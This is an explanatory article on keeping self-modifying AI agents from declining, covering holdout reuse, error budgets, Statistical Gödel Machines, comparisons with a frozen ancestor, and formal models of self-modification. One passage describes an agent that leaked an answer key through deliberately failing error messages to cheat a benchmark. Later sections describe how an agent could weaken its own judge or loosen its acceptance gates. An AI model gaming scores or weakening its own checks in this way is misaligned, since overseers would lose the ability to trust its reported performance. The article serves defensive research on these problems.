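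With 10,000 holdout tasks, an agent chosen in advance has at most a 2 exp(−50) chance, or about 4 × 10⁻²², of getting a score that is more than 5 points off. After 64 accept-or-reject replies, the bound on this chance for the final agent is 0.7%. After 72 replies, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

A rejection gives little information when nearly every reply is a rejection. If at most 10 of 200 replies are acceptances, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ possible series of replies, and the bound is about 1 in 100,000. A strict acceptance rule therefore keeps a test usable for more rounds. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in their SparseValidate method.

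The calculation assumes that the agent sees only the decisions. If it can also see which of the 10,000 tasks it failed, one reply may contain up to 10,000 bits. Developers can let the agent study its failures on a separate set of development tasks and show it only the decision from the holdout.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants submit many programs and see a score for each. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a scoreboard that reveals less. If a new score beats the best score released so far by more than a set margin, the scoreboard releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

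If each new released score must beat the last by at least 5 points, the score can rise only about 20 times, however many programs an entrant submits. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of released scores and show that the error grows at most with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. On an ordinary scoreboard, the error can grow with the square root of *k*.

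The guarantee holds for any strategy an entrant might use, so it requires a large test. For 200 submissions and a 5-point margin, the formula requires about 44,000 tasks to keep the released score within 10 points of the best true score with 99% probability. A test used once would need about 270. Doubling the submissions to 400 adds only about 3,000 tasks.

Blum and Hardt also attacked both kinds of scoreboard. The ordinary one, which the competition website Kaggle uses, quickly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two scoreboards didn't differ significantly. The Ladder therefore matters most when something searches hard for a higher score, as a self-modifying agent does.

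A 5-point margin would block most of the repair agent's good edits, which gain only a point or two. To clear the margin, the agent's developers could submit several edits together after each does well on development tasks. They would also have to count parallel lineages that share a test. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds.

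Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout*, Thresholdout, uses a training set of tasks, which the developers may use freely, and a separate holdout set. When they submit an agent, Thresholdout compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with carefully chosen random noise added. The number of submissions it can check grows exponentially with *n*, the number of tasks in the holdout set, as long as the developers overfit at most on the order of *n*² times. An agent that overfits in most rounds uses up that allowance much faster than one that rarely does.

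### Error budgets

Errors also accumulate when every decision uses fresh tasks. If a rule accepts 5% of useless edits, it will accept about 10 out of 200, and the chance that it accepts none is about 1 in 28,500.

Slightly harmful edits pass a significance test nearly as often as useless ones, and their effects add up. Suppose parent and child each attempt a different set of 1,000 tasks. An edit that lowers the success rate by 0.3 percentage points will pass a 5% significance test 3.8% of the time. After 800 such proposals, the agent will have accepted about 30 of them and lost about 9 points.

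An *error budget* limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. If the developers allow 5% in total and plan 200 tests, each test can use a significance level of 0.025%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement, they then need about three times as many tasks per test as at the 5% level.

If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the levels have to shrink so that their sum stays within the budget. One choice for test number *k* is

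*αₖ* = *δ* / [*k*(*k* + 1)],

where *δ* is the total budget. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and add up to *δ*. With a budget of 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the 200th 0.00012%. The 200th test needs about five times as many tasks as one at 5%.

Developers often want to stop a test early when the result looks clear. With an ordinary test, stopping early adds false acceptances. If developers check a two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, a useless change has about a 19% chance of appearing significant at least once. An *anytime-valid* test, such as ZayxShawn's betting rule with its target of 20 units, keeps its error rate no matter when the developers stop. To fit such a rule into an error budget, developers raise the target to 1/*αₖ*. The first test then requires 40 units and the 200th requires 804,000. If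 each win multiplies the money by 1.5, the minimum number of wins rises from 10 to 34.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, built these tools into a procedure for self-modification. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test:

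1. The system proposes changes and screens them on development data.
2. It freezes the child, the parent and the scoring rule.
3. It reserves a share of the error budget before it sees any results.
4. It tests parent and child on newly drawn tasks and accepts the child only if the evidence meets the level for that share.
5. It records the share as spent, even if the child failed or the test crashed.

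Only children that pass the screening use any of the budget. With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change, over any number of rounds, raises the expected score. The proof adds up the significance levels of all the tests and doesn't require the proposals to be independent.

The guarantee holds only if the measure of success stays the same throughout and each test remains valid given everything that happened before it. The agent must also be unable to alter the test, its data or the budget records. Developers can draw new random samples from one fixed pool of tasks, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. An agent could fit the pool ever more closely, with each test correctly confirming a gain, without getting better at other tasks.

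Wu and colleagues first tried the procedure on a program for numerical integration. Each proposal changed how finely the program divided each interval, and its score was the share of 36 problems the changed program solved within a set error. They ran each acceptance rule 2,000 times, with 40 rounds in each run.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Problems solved at the end | Paired comparisons per run |
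|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight problems only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The confirming test prevented the false acceptances, which all occurred in runs that had accepted a harmful change. The budget added overhead but no benefit here. Under a stricter error limit, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the two rules with a confirming test.

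In simulations with artificial gains and losses, the budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of useless changes, and it also blocked helpful ones. In a setting with small gains, it accepted 0.32 helpful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the 5% rule. The harmful changes in these simulations were large enough for either rule to catch. A budget should help more when an agent proposes hundreds of slightly harmful edits.

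A later revision of the paper adds a run with an image classifier. The first proposal, a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training), gained 11.7 points on development images and 11.9 in the confirming test, so the system accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on development images but scored slightly below its parent in 25,000 new draws, so the system kept the parent. On images not used in either decision, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. Two decisions are enough to show that the procedure runs, but too few to test a guarantee about long runs. Wu and colleagues treat the longer training runs from their first version as exploratory only.

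The guarantee doesn't ensure progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the levels have a finite sum and each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence, the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if good proposals never run out. Letting later tests gather more evidence can avoid this limit, but those tests need increasing resources. Starting a new budget also allows more acceptances, but the original guarantee no longer covers the whole run.

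### SEA and its certificates

Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes SEA, a larger design that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. SEA leaves the language model unchanged. One layer around the model chooses among short strategy instructions, and another holds the prompts, tools and step limits. Five controllers outside these layers decide what may change. After each round, they write a *certificate* that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the error budget used.

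One controller tests edits to the prompts and limits:

1. The model proposes an edit, such as a higher limit on the number of steps.
2. The edited agent tries one task, and the controller drops the edit if it shows no promise there.
3. Parent and child attempt the same set of tasks.
4. The controller calculates a lower bound on the average gain, at the level the budget allows.
5. It subtracts a correction for how far the edit shifts the distribution of scores, and accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a set tolerance below zero.

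SEA allots test *k* a share of the budget equal to *δ* divided by about 3.39 *k* log²(*k* + 1). The first test gets 61% of *δ*, but the allotments shrink more slowly than in Wu and colleagues' schedule. Sengupta found that with the more obvious divisor, 2*k* log²(*k* + 1), the allotments would exceed *δ* by 69% in total.

A tolerance above zero weakens the guarantee. If the tolerance is one point and the agent accepts 30 edits, it could lose up to 30 points even though every certificate is correct. As Wu and colleagues note, Jean Feng and colleagues studied this kind of loss in medical software in 2021 under the name *bio-creep*. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids it by requiring evidence of a strict improvement.

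Sengupta takes each statistical tool from published work but doesn't prove that the tools remain valid together when the agent generates its own proposals and data. The correction in step 5 also depends on a constant that the developers must choose, because nobody knows how to estimate it reliably during a run.

The experiments used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SEA solved 34 tasks, while a control with the same surrounding code but none of SEA's algorithms solved 29. With GLM 5.2, SEA solved 28 and the control solved 24. These runs left out the controller that tests edits because a round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven minutes for the other controllers combined.

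In a separate run, that controller worked alone and accepted no edits. The agent was therefore effectively the same as the control, but it solved 36 tasks instead of 29. If chance can produce a difference of seven tasks, single runs can't establish that SEA's gains of four and five are real. They also can't show whether the certificates prevent decline, since the controller never accepted an edit.

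In SEA, the model writes its own tests from the description of a bug, keeps those that fail on the buggy program, and uses them to debug it. SEA uses the official tests only to grade the finished repair, so the search can't overfit to them within a task.

### Adding up guaranteed gains

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, also limit the total error over a run, but they separate tasks the agent fails from tasks it already solves. Their rule accepts an edit only if, after allowing for error in each estimate, its gain on failed tasks outweighs the largest loss it could have caused on solved ones. Each accepted edit then has a guaranteed minimum gain. If the assumptions hold in every round, the latest version beats the first by at least the sum of these minimums, except with a probability no larger than the limit on total error. Developers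 have to refresh the reference data after accepting each edit, because the new version fails different tasks.

Suppose the repair agent solves 80% of its tasks, and the rule allows its success rate on those tasks to change by 5 points on average. An edit could then lower the overall success rate by up to 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so it must gain more than 4 points from failed tasks. At 95%, the possible loss is 4.75 points and only 5 points are left to gain, so even a small estimation error stops the rule from accepting any edit. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that measures each edit's actual losses can improve the agent beyond this ceiling, although confirming smaller gains may take more testing.

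### Higher scores without higher capability

An agent can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey on a personal blog, describes a case from the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents. One agent couldn't solve its task without cheating, so it built a solver that failed on purpose and put the answer key in its error messages. The agent then read the answers from those messages and submitted them.

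Fresh tasks don't expose a trick like this if the scoring has the same flaw on every task. An error budget doesn't help either, because the rise in score is real. The developers have to fix the scoring. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards in parts the agent can't modify, and its own system also restricts network access and scans the records of test runs for cheating. The repair agent's developers could do the scoring on a separate computer that receives only the finished patch and sends back no error messages.

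Researchers could also inspect a random sample of the repairs counted as successes. If 10% of those repairs are false, a sample of 50 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one. This works only if the inspector can recognise a false repair, which is harder when a patch passes every test but breaks something the tests don't cover.

### Comparing descendants with a frozen ancestor

None of these acceptance rules removes the need to measure capability directly. Since small losses are easier to see once they have added up, developers should keep an exact copy of the first version and compare later versions with it:

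1. Before the first round, save the whole agent, including the exact language model and its settings.
2. Set aside tasks that no acceptance decision will use, or collect new ones later.
3. After a planned number of accepted changes, run the saved version and the current one on these tasks, on identical machines.
4. If the current version does worse by more than chance would explain, stop and return to an earlier version.
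5. Use new tasks for the next comparison, since the result may influence what the agent does next.

Rerunning the first version matters because its old score may no longer be a fair comparison. If newly collected faults are harder to repair, both versions will score lower, but the difference between them will still measure the effect of the edits.

Suppose each accepted change costs 0.3 points and the agent solves about half its tasks. For two versions tested on *n* separate tasks each, the difference in their success rates has a variance of about 0.5/*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *D*, written as a fraction, with a two-sided 5% test, developers need

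*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / *D*².

| Accepted changes since the saved version | Total loss | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 436,000 |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 17,400 |
| 10 | 3 points | 4,360 |
| 20 | 6 points | 1,090 |
| 30 | 9 points | 480 |

The loss after 30 changes is 30 times as large as the loss after one, so detecting it takes 1/900 as many tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce the number further.

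Comparing each version only with a recent one wastes much of this advantage. If the developers test the agent on 480 tasks after every five changes and compare it with the version from five changes earlier, each comparison has only about a 7% chance of detecting the 1.5-point loss. The chance that at least one of six such comparisons raises an alarm is about 34%, whereas a single comparison with the original after 30 changes has an 80% chance of doing so.

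Developers also need to limit the total chance of a false alarm across repeated comparisons with the ancestor. If they plan ten comparisons and want that chance to be at most 5%, they can test each at the 0.5% level, which takes about 820 tasks per version instead of 480. They should also decide in advance what counts as a decline, and check important kinds of task separately. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for hidden regression tests, which check for lost abilities, and a way to roll back changes.

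A comparison with the first version can miss a decline that follows an early improvement. If the repair agent gains 12 points in its first 20 accepted changes and then loses 9 in the next 30, it will still be 3 points ahead of the original. The developers can save another copy after the first 20 changes and use it as a second reference. They should either decide in advance when to save it or retest it on fresh tasks, so that the comparison doesn't start from a lucky score.

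## When a modification changes the agent's own judgement

The acceptance rules described so far stay the same while the agent changes. But many agents can also edit the code that controls their own improvement. That code has an *editor*, which proposes changes, and a *judge*, which tests them and decides which to keep.

Damage to an agent's judge is usually worse than damage to its editor. For example, the repair agent's edits lower its score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Its judge tests the parent and child on separate sets of 1,000 tasks and accepts the child only if it scores at least 2.5 points higher.

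| State of the agent | Average change in capability per round |
|---|---|
| Editor and judge intact | +0.04 points |
| Worse editor (edits lose 4 points on average) | −0.01 points |
| Weaker judge (100 tasks each and a bar of zero) | −0.58 points |

If the agent's editor gets worse, the agent almost stops changing, because the judge rejects more than 98% of its edits. The agent declines quickly if the judge gets weaker, even though its edits are no worse than before. An edit that weakens the judge may even look attractive, since it shortens testing by nine tenths. Any later edit to restore the longer test would then need the weakened judge's approval.

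### Accepting only proven changes

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that evaluates changes. One part of the program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs that a rewrite is worthwhile. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program, its environment and its *utility function*, which scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

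Some changes are easy to justify this way. For example, a proof can show that a new sorting routine produces the same output as the old one in fewer steps. But nobody could prove that a new set of instructions will help a language model repair more programs, because that depends on billions of learned parameters and on faults nobody has seen yet. The machine may also have to pass up some helpful changes even with unlimited time, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent proof system of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable.

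A proof also depends on its axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful change is helpful.

### How small chances of failure multiply

Proof is attractive partly because, as Yudkowsky has pointed out, independent chances of failure compound over a long chain of rewrites. If each rewrite has a chance *p* of breaking the judge, the chance that the judge survives *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

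| Chance of failure per rewrite | Survives 100 rewrites | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 rewrites. Developers could hardly confirm such a low rate by testing, because they would need to see about 300,000 rewrites without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

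This calculation assumes that failures are independent and permanent. If the only danger is a false axiom present from the start, and the chance of that is 1%, the agent has a 99% chance of surviving any number of rewrites. Developers with an archive can also undo failures. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking the judge, but the developers notice and reverse 99 of every 100 failures, the chance of a lasting failure is 0.01% per rewrite. The judge then has about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

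A weakened judge harms an agent gradually. In the repair agent's case, each round with the weakened judge leaves it about 0.62 points worse off than a round with the original. If each round has a small chance *p* of weakening the judge, a run of *n* rounds will have about *pn*²/2 rounds with a weak judge on average. The expected loss therefore grows with the square of *n*, while the gains from the intact judge grow only in proportion to *n*. To break even, the agent needs *p* to be below about 0.13% over 100 rounds, or about 0.013% over 1,000.

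### A perfect optimiser loses nothing

An agent that always makes the best choice does not have this problem. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2016 in a formal model, which *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extended to imperfect agents.

In this model, a *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do based on everything that has happened so far. At each step, the agent takes an action in the world and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step, either its current one or another. The agent then receives an observation from the world and a utility between 0 and 1.

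The agent values early utility more than late utility. It multiplies the utility of the next step by a *discount factor* *γ*, which is slightly below 1, the utility of the step after that by *γ*², and so on. The highest possible total is

1 + *γ* + *γ*² + … = 1/(1 − *γ*),

which is 100 when *γ* = 0.99.

The proof requires that the agent's policy affect its utility and its beliefs about the world only through the actions that the policy takes. The agent must also predict the consequences of changing its policy and judge them by its current utility function. Under these conditions, replacing a later policy with the original one would leave the expected utility unchanged.

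A later policy can't do better than the original, because the original already achieves the maximum expected utility. If a later policy did worse, switching to it would have lowered the agent's expected utility, so a perfect optimiser would have kept the original.

The same reasoning explains why such an agent keeps its goals. Suppose the repair agent considers adopting the goal of writing the shortest possible patches. It rejects the change because its present goal is to produce working repairs, and it expects to produce fewer of them under the new goal. An agent that judged each future by the goal it would have by then could accept the change, because short patches are easier to produce than working ones.

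### When choices are slightly wrong

No real agent always makes the best choice, so Tětek and colleagues asked what happens when an agent's choices are almost the best. An *ε-optimiser* is an agent whose choice has an expected discounted utility within *ε* of the best available. Without self-modification, an agent that meets this standard in every situation never loses more than *ε* from any point onwards.

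With self-modification, the guarantee weakens over time. Suppose the agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step *t*, its current policy may have an expected utility from then on that is lower than the original policy's by as much as

min(*ε*/*γ*ᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − *γ*)).

To see why, let *δ* be the expected loss from step *t* onwards. At step 1, the agent discounts this loss by a further factor of *γ*ᵗ⁻¹. An ε-optimiser can lose at most *ε* as measured at step 1, so *γ*ᵗ⁻¹*δ* ≤ *ε*. Dividing by *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ gives the first part of the bound. The second part holds because the agent can't lose more than the highest possible total.

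With *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99, the bound doubles about every 69 steps and reaches its maximum after about 917:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 301 | 0.2 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 901 | 85 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of *γ* of this bound. It has a series of policies, each of which hands over to the next. The early policies always take the good action, but those from a certain step onwards always take the worthless one. With these numbers, the change can come at step 918. When the agent evaluates it at step 1, a total loss from that point amounts to 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or just under 0.01, so the original choice still meets the standard.

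By step 900, the agent would lose about 83 points if it stayed on this course. An ε-optimiser would leave it immediately, but the agent's policy at step 900 isn't one. The standard of *ε* applied only to the loss as judged from step 1, and later policies didn't have to meet it. If each policy were an ε-optimiser in the situations it reached, the loss would never exceed *ε*.

### How discounting drives the result

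The loss can grow because the agent gives so little weight to the distant future. The next table fixes *ε* at one ten-thousandth of the highest possible total, which makes different discount factors comparable.

| Discount factor | Step at which the bound reaches its maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 918 |
| 0.999 | 9,207 |

Making better choices helps much less than looking further ahead. With *γ* = 0.99, cutting *ε* to a tenth postpones a possible total loss by only 229 steps.

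If the agent's users care little about the distant future, the late losses don't matter to them. Tětek and colleagues are concerned about agents whose designers introduced discounting for convenience, for example because planning far ahead takes too much computation. A judge that considers only the next test is roughly equivalent to such an agent, and might accept an edit that adds a point now but makes the agent's code harder to improve for the next hundred rounds.

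The bound also applies to an average over everything that might happen. Suppose an edit makes the agent useless after an event that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The agent loses at most 100 points if the event occurs, so the expected loss is at most 0.01. An ε-optimiser may therefore accept the edit, even though the agent will fail almost completely if the event occurs.

The result describes the worst case, and most ε-optimisers might never come close to it. Tětek and colleagues expect many realistic models of imperfect choice to behave similarly over long periods, but they haven't proved it. They note that an agent whose errors vary randomly might need a quite different analysis. They also ask whether an agent that knew its own error rate would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would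 be just as error-prone.

In this model, nobody outside the agent corrects it. If developers restored the original policy every 100 steps, and that policy was still an ε-optimiser in each situation where it was restored, the loss in the example above would never exceed about 0.03 points. This figure doesn't include irreversible damage the agent has already done to its surroundings, because the bound compares only what each policy can achieve from the present situation.

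### Wrong knowledge with perfect choices

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge. For instance, an agent might overestimate how often a certain kind of fault occurs, but make the choice that would be best if its estimate were right. Such an agent may do badly, but its largest possible loss doesn't grow over time. It is a perfect optimiser by its own beliefs, so Everitt's result applies, and it never switches to a policy that it expects to do worse.

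Suppose the agent's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most *ε*. The best policy then looks at most *ε* worse than it is, and the agent chooses a policy that looks at least as good. The chosen policy may be up to *ε* worse than it looks, so the total loss is at most 2*ε*. This bound is the same at every step.

A constant limit isn't necessarily a low one. Here are three kinds of wrong knowledge, with *γ* = 0.99 unless the table gives another value:

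| What the agent gets wrong | Largest possible loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| The utility of each step, by up to 0.01 | 2% |
| The probabilities of observations, by up to 0.0001 | 2% |
| The probabilities of observations, by up to 0.01 | 99.5% |
| The discount factor (0.99 instead of 0.999) | 87% |

Errors about probabilities do so much harm because they can compound from step to step. In one example, a single bad observation ends all future utility. The agent believes that each of two actions carries a 1% risk of this observation per step, but one carries no risk and the other carries 2%. Since the two look equally good to the agent, it may always take the risky one, which leaves it with about a third of the utility it could have had.

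If an agent has every kind of error at once, the separate bounds add up, and only the part due to imperfect choices grows over time. An agent with a lower discount factor may neglect what its users want in the long run, and its imperfect choices may do damage sooner, but its errors about probabilities have less time to compound. Tětek and colleagues note that changing the discount factor can therefore sometimes improve the overall guarantee.

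A language model that edits its own code probably makes both kinds of error. A fixed assumption that shorter instructions always work better is wrong knowledge, while sometimes picking an edit that the model's own analysis rated lower is imperfect choice. Developers can rarely distinguish these errors using the model's scores alone, so they can't rely on the more favourable result.

### Losing the ability to learn

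A self-modification can also leave an agent less able to learn from its experience. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem using the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of rules is by the largest number of examples the family can label in every possible way.

For example, suppose an agent places each fault at a point on a line and uses the sign of a polynomial at that point to predict whether the fault is easy or hard to repair. A polynomial of degree *d* can match any labels on *d* + 1 different points, so the VC dimension is *d* + 1. If the labels on 20 known faults were assigned by coin toss, a polynomial of degree 19 could still match them all, but it would be right only half the time on new faults. The agent therefore can't tell from a perfect fit whether it has learned anything.

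Learning theory shows that if a family of rules has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples, the rule that fits them best is very likely to be nearly as accurate as the best rule in the family, whatever kind of examples the agent meets. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension, and if the dimension is infinite, no number is enough to guarantee this.

An agent that modifies itself can change its family of prediction rules. Wang and colleagues therefore consider every rule the agent could reach through modifications it would accept. They prove that the guarantee holds if and only if this whole reachable family has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A version that contains a single fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if the agent can move to a version with any rule at all, the reachable family has an infinite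 VC dimension.

They divide self-modification into five kinds:

| What changes | Example for the repair agent | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| The learning procedure | A new training schedule | No effect on the family of rules |
| The representation | A larger store of past repairs | Can enlarge the family |
| The architecture | An added planning step | Can enlarge the family |
| The computing system | Less permanent memory | Can make learning impossible |
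| The judge | A new rule for accepting edits | Determines which rules the agent reaches |

Limiting flexibility doesn't always ensure that an agent can learn, because its memory may be too small. The family of rules "answer yes if the number is at least *k*", where *k* can be any whole number, has a VC dimension of 1 and is easy to learn. But a learner with only 1,000 possible memory states can distinguish at most 1,000 values of *k*, so it can't learn most of these rules however many examples it sees.

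### Proofs that don't protect learning

The agents in Wang and colleagues' model accept a change only if they can prove that it immediately raises their utility, but they can still destroy their ability to learn. Suppose utility increases with both the fit to known examples and the flexibility of the agent's hypothesis family. Suppose also that the agent can always find an edit that adds at least one to the family's VC dimension without worsening the fit. Each such edit provably raises utility, so the agent keeps accepting them, and the reachable family becomes infinitely flexible.

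Few designers would reward flexibility directly, so this example is somewhat artificial. Wang and colleagues reply that any agent free to make its family more flexible can cross the same boundary, even if its utility contains no such reward. Their example doesn't show that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would fail in this way, because that machine must prove a gain in expected utility over the future, not just an immediate one.

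An agent that loses the guarantee won't necessarily get worse, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of examples, including ones the agent will never meet. Large neural networks are often flexible enough to fit random labels, yet they still predict new data well. Unlimited flexibility is therefore a reason for a developer to test the agent on fresh tasks, but it isn't evidence that the agent has declined.

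### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two conditions, or gates, for an agent that fits its prediction rule to one set of examples and checks it on a separate validation set.

1. The error on the validation set must fall by at least 2*e* + *τ*, where *e* is the largest difference to expect between measured and true error, and *τ* is a margin that the developers choose.
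2. The modified agent's rules must all belong to a family that the developers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*.

If the estimate of *e* is right, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least *τ*. The new version's true error is at most *e* above its measured error, and the old version's true error is at most *e* below its measured error, so a measured gap of 2*e* + *τ* leaves a true gap of at least *τ*. This also limits the number of changes the agent can accept. If the agent starts with a 40% error, the best rule in the family has a 25% error, and *τ* is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

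Developers can reuse the same validation set in every round, because *e* covers every rule in the family at once. They must set the family and the margins before they look at the results. Unlike the error budgets discussed earlier, this rule doesn't become stricter as the number of tests grows, but it is very strict from the start. Apart from constant factors, *e* is about

√((*K* + ln(1/*α*)) / *n*),

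where *n* is the number of validation examples and *α* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With *K* = 50, *α* = 5% and 10,000 examples, *e* is about 7 points, so an edit must show a gain of nearly 15 points. Reducing *e* to one point takes about 530,000 examples. The proofs don't show how much improvement the rule would block in a real agent.

The guarantee also fails if the agent can change the gates. An agent that gains utility from more flexible rules has a reason to raise *K*. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the agent, or requiring any new judge to keep the same limit on the reachable family. The last option requires a way to check the new judge, and that check may itself need checking. They don't claim to have solved this regress.

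### Harris's tree of designs

The models so far describe a single agent, but there may also be many versions that design their own successors. In Harris's model, each program designs the next generation, and a program's fitness is the computing power that people grant to its descendants.

Harris models the possible programs as an infinite tree. Each branch leads from a program to one that it might design and has a certain probability, and no branch leads back to an earlier design. Harris chose a tree because there are so many possible programs that a process is very unlikely to return to an earlier design by chance. The number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

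Over the long run, a program's success depends less on its own fitness than on that of its descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has 3 members and B's has 2. After ten generations, A's line still has 3 members, while B's has 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Harris measures this long-run success by the *lineage exponent*, which is calculated by averaging the fitness of a program's living descendants in each generation, then taking the geometric mean of these averages over more and more generations. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) If the averages alternate between 4 and 1, the lineage exponent is 2, although their ordinary mean is 2.5. In the example, A has an exponent of 1 and B an exponent of 2.

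A program's descendants can never have a higher lineage exponent than the program itself, because their success is part of its own. Some choices therefore permanently rule out later gains. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and each design step raises or lowers fitness by an amount that starts at 1/2 and halves each time. If every step raises fitness, it approaches 2, but if the first step lowers it, it can never exceed 1.

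In a large population, lineages that improve eventually outgrow those that decline, but a single lineage has no such protection. An agent that followed one random branch of this tree would have a 50% chance of taking the wrong first step and losing half its potential.

### How fitness can fall to zero

Fitness doesn't have to rise in the basic model. If every program designs just one successor, with half its own fitness, then fitness falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on towards zero. Selection can't prevent this, because each generation contains only one kind of program and the parents are gone.

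One remedy would be to require every program to have at least some fixed chance, *η*, of designing a successor as fit as itself. This keeps the long-run geometric mean of fitness at or above *η* times the best reachable value. If *η* is 10% and the best reachable fitness is 100, the floor is 10. But the average may still fluctuate, because a successor can be as fit as its parent but worse at designing successors.

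Harris's guarantee that average fitness converges on the best reachable value therefore also requires that fitness has an upper limit and that each program has a chance of at least *η* of producing a locked copy, which only ever copies itself.

The numbers above can illustrate the proof. Divide the population into locked copies with a fitness above 95 and everything else:

- The locked copies multiply by more than 95 in each generation, and all their descendants stay in the group.
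- Programs with a fitness of 95 or less multiply by at most 95.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness above 95 have at most 100 descendants each, but at least 10% of these are locked copies that join the first group. That leaves at most 90 outside it.

The locked copies therefore outgrow everything else and eventually make up almost the whole population. The same argument works for 99, 99.9 or any other level below 100.

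Almost every program in the final population has therefore stopped changing. The theorem also puts no limit on how long this takes, and it could take an extremely long time if only a very unlikely series of designs leads to the best programs.

The upper limit on fitness also matters, because without one, a new program may be so fit that its children outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if most of those children are failures. If this keeps happening and *η* is 10%, nearly 90% of the population may have a fitness of zero at any time, even while average fitness reaches new highs. Fitness has an upper limit when developers allot computing power in proportion to a score out of 100, but it may have none when they allot it according to how much money each version earns.

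If fitness has a limit and average capability depends smoothly on fitness, the process converges on the capability of the fittest programs, which aren't necessarily the most capable. The model also leaves out things real agents might do, such as merging code from different lines or adapting their designs in response to other programs.

### What the four models assume

These models reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about error, testing and copying:

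| Model | Source of error | How changes are judged | Protection of earlier versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | None | The agent predicts the effects perfectly | It can always keep its policy | No loss |
| Tětek and colleagues | Choices slightly below the best | The agent uses its own imperfect judgement | Nobody restores the original | Possible loss grows exponentially |
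| Wang and colleagues | Limited data | Two gates on separate data | A rejected change leaves the old version in place | Steady gains while the gates hold |
| Harris | Programs may design worse successors | People allot computing power by fitness | Only locked copies persist | Best reachable fitness, if it has a limit |

None of them covers an agent that edits its own judge, relies on a noisy test and has an archive. The repair agent would come closest to Wang and colleagues' model if its developers ran the judge on a separate computer that the agent couldn't write to. The agent could then damage only its editor, and in the opening example it would lose at most about a hundredth of a point per round.

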